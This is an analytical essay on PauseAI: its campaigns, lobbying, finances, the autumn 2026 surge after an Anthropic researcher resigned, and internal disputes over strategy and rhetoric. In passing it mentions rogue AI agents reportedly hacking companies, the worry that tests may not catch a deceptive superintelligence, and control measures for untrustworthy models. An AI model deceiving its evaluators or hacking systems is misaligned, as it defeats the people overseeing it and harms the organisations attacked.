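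PauseAI ran its first federation-wide campaign in the same month, around the AI summit in India. Twelve chapters took part, and supporters used a tool called Activoice to send thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Activoice lets someone send a personalised message in under a minute, and it gave PauseAI its first real figures for participation. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians care more about how many letters they receive than how well the letters are written, though a letter that takes a minute to send is weaker evidence of commitment than one that takes an evening.

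### Lobbying in Brussels, Berlin and Washington

Eight of the European Parliament's 720 members attended the February conference, where Stuart Russell gave the main speech. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose models towards conditional limits on development above certain capabilities, which is close to PauseAI's own proposal. In Germany, the chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected 152 professors' signatures for a statement supporting red lines.

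PauseAI US held a conference in Washington in 2026 and arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people. It trained them to speak politely and frankly, obey the law and follow up afterwards. The volunteers asked each office to support a treaty and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask it to back the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme. PauseAI US considers it worth spending some of its small lobbying budget on.

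One participant, who works at MIRI, was impressed but found it hard to tell how well the meetings had gone, since congressional staff are polite to everybody. The participants also protested outside the Capitol, where few passers-by paid attention. The bill was stuck in the Senate's commerce committee at the time. Several of the offices belonged to Democrats, who had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled.

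### Members and money

By mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer for PauseAI. Its French chapter, the first to support itself, had more than a hundred paying members. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups and wanted 75 by the end of the year.

PauseAI has spent an average of roughly $200,000 a year since 2023. Da Rui and Fournes said in mid-2026 that the money would run out in October. They needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to expand in every area. PauseAI US had three staff, a projected annual budget of $440,000 and a fundraising goal of $1 million for 2026.

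These sums are tiny compared with what AI companies spend, and the record above looks like rather good value for the money. Time may be a tighter limit than funding. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. Starting from mid-2026, that could mean 2028, which is later than the AI Futures Project now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers.

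### Autumn 2026

The surge of public attention began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). One colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). The heads of frontier AI companies then called for a slowdown, which Hiscott and Hendrycks say increased public attention further (*AISN #81*, 2026).

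Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Foot also mentions news stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies, but Miller credits Coxon: "Suddenly the message clicks." PauseAI demonstrated at Downing Street on 15 or 16 September (reports differ) and in Berlin. The Berlin rally was among the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), which ran under a headline about why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets. On 17 September protesters held a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco outside Dreamforce, a large software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

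These events fit the theory quite well. PauseAI had said that an opportunity would come suddenly, and when it came, the organisation was able to hold rallies within a week and give newcomers something to join. But PauseAI did not create the opportunity. Da Rui and Fournes count researchers who walk out of labs as a force for elite agreement, one of the two conditions they leave mainly to others.

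PauseAI's next big march, from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November, showed how much of the surge had lasted. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that around 1,000 people protested and that PauseAI called it its largest rally. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, says only "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* ("Hundreds of activists in England call for tougher AI regulation"). Even if 1,000 is right and "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, the turnout equalled one in twenty of those who had signed up, though it was still perhaps three times that of the February march.

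Other groups were growing too. Irreplaceable built an online poll around the Anthropic warning in September, and a "Freeze AI" walkout followed in October. On 5 December, hundreds of people joined the March Against The Machines, organised by Pull The Plug and the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug objects to surveillance, the use of copyrighted work, environmental damage and the unchecked power of technology companies, and asks for regulation and democratic oversight, without mentioning superintelligence or a pause. Such groups make opposition to AI more visible, but a minister could satisfy them by restricting data centres without limiting the training of frontier models.

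### What the polls measure

Supporters of a pause often quote American polls that put support between 64% and 69%, but those two figures come from different questions. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% were in favour. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or at all. Only the 2025 question is similar to what PauseAI wants, and neither covered an international treaty, its enforcement or its cost.

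The wording of the question also matters a good deal. YouGov found 58% to 61% support when it tried other versions in 2023, and the think tank Rethink Priorities found 51% when it repeated the exercise. More Americans seem to favour a pause than oppose one, but the size of the majority is much less certain, and an industry campaign about lost jobs or Chinese rivals could reduce it.

Polls of this kind are also weak evidence of how much people care. Someone can favour a pause when a pollster asks and never think of it at an election, which is the problem PauseAI's theory starts from. Irreplaceable's *Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?* is a poor guide to either question. It quotes the warning and then asks whether it makes the reader more worried. On 22 September it had 122 signers against a goal of 5,000, though new ones were arriving every minute or so. The sign-ups in September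 are better evidence that concern had deepened, because people had to do something, and a politician visibly losing a seat over AI would be better evidence still.

### Whether small protests work

Da Rui and Fournes take their account of what impresses politicians from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who named four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested these qualities by showing Belgian politicians versions of a television news report about a demonstration, varying each quality in turn. The reports changed how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. Numbers and unity had the most effect.

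The experiment supports the idea that politicians respond to protest, but its implications for PauseAI are mixed. PauseAI's message is unusually unified, but its numbers are low, and its alliances with groups that have other complaints could weaken that unity. The experiment also measured politicians' intentions just after they had watched a report, with no lobbyist arguing the other side.

There is evidence that much larger protests can have lasting effects. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues studied the rallies that the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and public spending, held on a single day in 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, more or less at random. Where it stayed dry, the local movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in the following year's election, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively.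 But hundreds of thousands of people attended these rallies, and they had a major party to vote for. A march of 300 or 1,000 people may still bring press coverage and recruits, but it may not affect votes in the same way.

### Changes in policy

The change that PauseAI most plausibly helped to bring about was at Google DeepMind, though it fell far short of a pause. The *Time* article about the open letter revealed that the company had not given AISI access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, the company gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests some influence, though the company may have planned to give early access anyway.

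In Brussels, Benifei's suggestion has not become law. In Washington, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's letter, which passed 100 million views within days, with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, said in September that the government should "heed the warnings" of those "at the forefront" of developing AI. She spoke in the same week as the Downing Street protest but cited the developers. Years of campaigning may have made politicians readier to listen to insiders, which would be a real contribution, though one that is hard to see.

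### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

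They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and can become more capable without getting better at predicting text.

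The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is part of what Elmore asked for in 2023. Unlike PauseAI's plan, it lets training continue up to each limit and relies on agreement between companies rather than a treaty. Still, two leading labs were now arguing about how to measure a limit, when no leading lab had complied with the 2023 open letter.

There is no known link between the proposal and PauseAI. The proposal came nine days after the London march, but company heads had already called for a slowdown in September, after Coxon resigned. PauseAI US refuses on principle to work with the labs, so any influence it had on OpenAI must have come through public opinion. Its effect there is hard to separate from the effects of Coxon, his colleagues and the models' behaviour.

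## Why people who share PauseAI's fears dispute its strategy

Many people who think advanced AI could wipe out humanity do not support PauseAI. Some oppose a pause itself, because of the overhang or competition from China. Others would welcome a pause but think PauseAI's way of demanding one makes it less likely or does harm in the process. They have argued about this mostly on the forums of two overlapping communities: effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who gather on the website LessWrong. Elmore was a prominent effective altruist for a decade before she broke with the movement over AI.

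### Political capital

The most common complaint is that a full pause is too much to ask for. Critics say that officials will listen to AI safety advocates only so often, and that opening with an impossible demand makes the rest easy to ignore. Some critics are glad that PauseAI is keeping the idea of a pause alive in case of a disaster, but in the meantime they would rather persuade companies to adopt control measures, which limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do.

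Suppose, for illustration, that moderate lobbying has a 40% chance of winning a law requiring testing. A loud campaign for a pause lowers that chance to 35% but adds a 2% chance of a pause. The campaign is then worthwhile only if a pause is worth more than two and a half times as much as the testing law. Someone who doubts that tests can catch a deceptive superintelligence would easily value a pause that highly. Elmore would reject these numbers because she expects a radical demand to make testing look moderate, and so make a testing law more likely.

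Fournes replies that the "real product" of PauseAI's work is a large group of voters who understand the danger and would also support red lines or an international agency. He organises them around a pause because a movement needs one simple demand, and he is happy for policy groups to make softer requests of officials. When a reader pointed out that the American government had abruptly banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without pressure from a mass movement, he conceded that politicians sometimes act unprompted, but added that another executive could reverse such a decision just as quickly.

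He also admits that the demand has a drawback. He says Yoshua Bengio and others like him keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position, which hides some of PauseAI's support. Nobody has measured whether PauseAI's demand helps or hurts smaller bills. PauseAI US raises both the demand and smaller bills with congressional offices, so its meetings could provide some evidence.

### Coalitions and party politics

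Other critics accuse PauseAI of copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that climate campaigners have, and of trying to unite everyone who opposes AI, from environmentalists to copyright lobbyists. These groups want different laws. Restrictions on image generators, for example, might please illustrators without making extinction any less likely. Expensive compliance rules could even strengthen the largest companies by driving out independent researchers.

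Elmore considers PauseAI's breadth a virtue. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she describes it as a grassroots coalition rather than an ideology. Fournes thinks a precise demand protects the movement from capture, because a politician who offers something else has clearly not met it. That protection is weaker when PauseAI also backs a ban on training with copyrighted material, because it is then hard to tell PauseAI's own cause from an ally's.

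A mass movement could also turn AI safety into a party issue, so that one side opposes it because the other supports it. PauseAI has tried to avoid this. After Coxon's resignation, Fournes told supporters to brief conservatives too, because "survival is a non-partisan issue". He suggested telling Donald Trump that a treaty with Xi Jinping might win him the Nobel Peace Prize. Republicans and Democrats sponsored AI bills together in 2025 and 2026, so the issue had not yet split along party lines.

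### Slogans and standards of reasoning

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who then worked at OpenAI, was more worried about how campaigning affects the campaigners. During a 2023 debate about a pause, he wrote that he too would like AI to develop more slowly and that public advocacy for strong regulation could be valuable. But he feared that the AI safety community would come to resemble the environmental movement, where some people oppose nuclear power or carbon capture because these might make people feel better without solving the "real problem". Ngo thought AI campaigners might likewise turn against the most productive safety research. He noticed that some people already hesitated to pay for ChatGPT, though their subscriptions made no real difference to OpenAI, and asked whether hacker culture could have developed among people who boycotted computers.

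One reader responded with the opposite scenario. Technical researchers might make steady progress but still be too slow, while activists achieved as much as environmentalists, who had won national laws and hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. Ngo replied that money speeds up alignment research less than renewable energy, because progress in alignment is harder to measure. Another reader said that people could adopt the activists' true beliefs without the false ones.

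Elmore's later remarks confirm part of Ngo's prediction. She expects meaningful technical safety work only after a pause, and she thinks testing models can be almost worse than useless if no decision depends on the results. She may be right about that, but her attitude is in tension with PauseAI's need for evidence. In a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an organiser told a researcher that PauseAI's meetings with politicians "could not work" without technical research to point to.

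The slogans seem a smaller problem. One critic called the protests juvenile and recalled protesters describing AI executives as evil. When challenged, he found a video of protesters chanting that several companies "suck" and that Demis Hassabis was "reckless". A defender replied that this was tame for a protest.

### Pausing alone

Many safety researchers do not want a relatively careful company to stop while its rivals carry on, because the least careful would then lead. Elmore, who calls this reasoning the "Anthropic defense", discussed it in 2026 with the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She objects that the company's excuse depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the company itself gets to decide. If Anthropic raced only because it had to, she said, it would have called for a pause as soon as the American and Chinese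 presidents began talking about guardrails.

She has a point about the excuse, which nobody can check, but that does not mean one company's halt would make the world safer. A conditional pledge, of the kind Anthropic has moved towards, would be easier to judge.

Another critic fears that if companies halted development, the most advanced AI work would move to military laboratories within about three years. A treaty would then have to cover secret weapons research, which governments are least willing to let inspectors see.

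### Warnings that feed the race

Early warnings about superintelligence deterred some people from building it but convinced others that they should build it first. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, had probably done more than anyone to accelerate the technology. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

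One supporter of a pause fears that lobbying will repeat the mistake with governments, which have far more power than start-ups. Some governments would hold back because of the danger, but others would conclude that AI is powerful and start developing it too. The writer gave pause advocacy about a 50% chance of doing more good than harm.

An opponent of this view answered that the race had already begun, and that governments entering it might even slow it by dividing up the talent and chips. The first writer replied that attention is a matter of degree and can always increase. That is true, but the argument has lost force since then. By late 2026 AI companies were worth more than a trillion dollars and governments were planning huge data centres, so most officials probably already knew, without PauseAI, that AI is powerful.

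### Working for an AI company

Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for a company trying to build superintelligence, even on safety. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, she responded with one word, "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Carlsmith had written that the technology had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future.

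She gives several reasons:

- Safety researchers either work for the companies or depend on them for access to models, which leaves nobody independent to hold the companies to account.
- People who hope to change the industry from within are "quickly captured and then rationalize together".
- A good reputation for safety helps a company recruit and makes its other work more acceptable.
- The companies impose a risk on everyone without asking, so the public is entitled to condemn the people who help them.

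Elmore warned about capture by AI companies in *Selling out to AI companies is bad*. One reader took no position on whether everyone should stay away from the companies, but thought the warning worth heeding because people tend to underestimate how far money and prestige will change their views. Nearly everyone also believes they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. The reader suggested that anyone who joins should live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company and announce in advance what would make them leave. Another reader called Elmore's advice overstated and probably harmful.

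In the same discussion in April 2025, a commenter called calebp defended such jobs, arguing that people who care about safety could steer a company when it mattered most and do research with far more resources than anyone outside has. Another argument for staying is that a company would still have people to present as safety staff after a mass resignation, because many employees work on related problems, such as stopping models from flattering users, without thinking much about extinction, and most of them would stay.

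Both sides can cite the events of autumn 2026. Coxon left Anthropic and warned the public, which is what Elmore wants employees to do. But people took his warning seriously because he had worked there and because colleagues who were still there supported him. Condemning employees before they speak out might discourage the next one from doing so, but it might also persuade someone to leave sooner.

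Elmore has gone further in a thought experiment she calls "Holly's basilisk". She imagines that the world recognises the danger just in time, stops, and then wants justice. She compares the result to the Nuremberg trials, where the Allies tried Nazi leaders for crimes against humanity, a charge that had not existed when those leaders acted. She told Shapira that she does not advocate executions or vigilante justice. She thinks prison would be just for people who knowingly put everyone at risk, though she might spare them in return for help removing the danger. Mainly she wants employees to imagine how others will judge them, and to leave their jobs.

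Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, disagreed; he would make building superintelligence a crime and punish only those who did it after the law took effect. Other sympathisers think that laws against reckless endangerment might already apply, and that asking for a trial is the opposite of asking for violence. A practical objection to such trials is that people who expect prison if a pause succeeds have a strong reason to prevent one.

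### The radical flank effect

Some of Elmore's defenders say her harshness makes others look reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's extreme wing can raise or lower support for its moderates.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. The radical group's tactics, rather than its aims, produced the effect. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive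 of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

The extreme wing often loses support itself. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that disruptive or harmful protests reduced support for the movements that used them. Violence is riskier still. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied nonviolent campaigns since 1900 and found that an armed wing tended to reduce the number of people taking part, though it did not reliably help or hurt the campaigns' chances overall.

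None of this research tested harsh words about individuals, which is what people dispute in Elmore's case. Her organisation's tactics are lawful, and it seeks much the same treaty as PauseAI. The benefit also depends on people seeing the two groups as different, but they share a name. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes' essay said that whatever either organisation does reflects on both.

Stop AI, another American group, better fits the description of a radical flank. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore says she removed its founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts. One of the founders later allegedly assaulted a Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and then disappeared. According to Fortune, Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed both founders in 2025 and remained committed to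 nonviolence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked Altman's house in San Francisco with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a suspect, a 20-year-old man according to Fortune. Some online commentators called him a PauseAI activist.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the group's contact with him. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI said he had held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

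The larger argument was about whether telling people that AI may kill them encourages violence. By Elmore's account, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt began blaming PauseAI's rhetoric for the attack on Altman before she knew that the suspect had posted on its Discord server. Elmore replied that, by the same logic, calling her a violent revolutionary could inspire an attack on her, and she did receive some frightening comments.

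PauseAI argued that frightened people need a peaceful way to act, and that without organised movements they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, but the case gives it little support. If the allegation is true, the man had found such a movement and it did not stop him. But 34 messages in two years are poor evidence that it radicalised him. Some people in the AI safety community do accept that telling people "these people are going to kill you" invites a response with no obvious limit. A movement that believes the warning can hardly stop giving it, but it can be careful about how it talks about individuals.

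### The break with PauseAI US

By 1 September 2026 Fournes had emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The stated reason was that PauseAI criticises people's actions but does not attack their character. It said such attacks conflict with its commitment to nonviolence and make it harder to win people over. Fournes said he still looked forward to working with American supporters.

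Yudkowsky supported the separation, though not all of the reasoning. He said that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change its name. Somebody in Britain said they had been reluctant to join because of Elmore's hostility, which they had assumed PauseAI endorsed.

Several people who disliked Elmore's approach still objected to the rule. They argued that actions are the best evidence of character, and that anyone negotiating with a company needs to know whether its leaders keep their word. They thought it absurd to treat criticizing someone's character as a kind of violence. If Elmore had judged people unfairly, PauseAI could have said so and asked for better evidence.

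A narrower rule would answer much of this objection. PauseAI could record that a company withdrew a promise and let each member decide whether to trust the person responsible. It can check the record, but it cannot speak for thousands of members about that person's motives. This would be a sensible policy for a broad campaign even without a theory about violence.

As one critic summarised her case, Elmore favours confrontation because the situation is an emergency, polite criticism is too easy to ignore, and anger brings in donations and recruits and may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She conceded to Shapira that she often writes with more anger than necessary. Readers of her December 2025 fundraising appeal disagreed about the results of this approach. One, who supported grassroots work, thought she was driving away people who were still undecided, while another said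 her bluntness attracted effective altruists who had grown tired of their movement's manners. She told those who held the first view that she wanted people to join because they believed in the work, "not bc I was nice to them".

Coxon resigned a week later, and most of the people who then rushed to sign up are unlikely to have known that there were two organisations, let alone that one had disowned the other's leader.

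### Money

The disputes affect funding because few large donors pay for AI safety work. Open Philanthropy, then the largest and now called Coefficient Giving, declined to explore pause advocacy in 2023. Elmore believes it was serving Anthropic's interests. Open Philanthropy's first chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, but that doesn't establish why the funder declined. In late 2025 Elmore named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among her backers and denied that PauseAI US was struggling to raise money.

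After the break, a commenter on LessWrong said that SFF had stopped funding all advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence. The commenter said SFF defined such calls broadly enough to include a joke in which a fictional character calls for violence, and that PauseAI had lost its chance of a grant as a result. According to the commenter, big donors were angry in substantial part because of PauseAI US, and PauseAI made its rule about character because it was anxious not to upset them. Another commenter thought PauseAI US might now fail for lack of money. These are outsiders' interpretations, and PauseAI gave a different reason for the rule.

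If these critics are right, the radical flank effect worked in reverse here. *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), by the sociologist Herbert Haines, found that donors gave more to moderate civil rights groups as Black radicalism grew in the 1960s. Those donors could tell the moderate groups from the radical ones, whereas PauseAI may be suffering from a radical flank that carries its own name.

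PauseAI was already short of money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and *One year of PauseAI UK* records that its grant from the international body ran only until the middle of 2026. The international body expected to run out of money in October. Fournes then reported a donation that would have funded it for about two more months, until December, and said that if the money ran out, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers.

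PauseAI led the November march in London, so it was still active after its October deadline. The march does not show whether PauseAI could still pay its staff, because volunteers can organise one.
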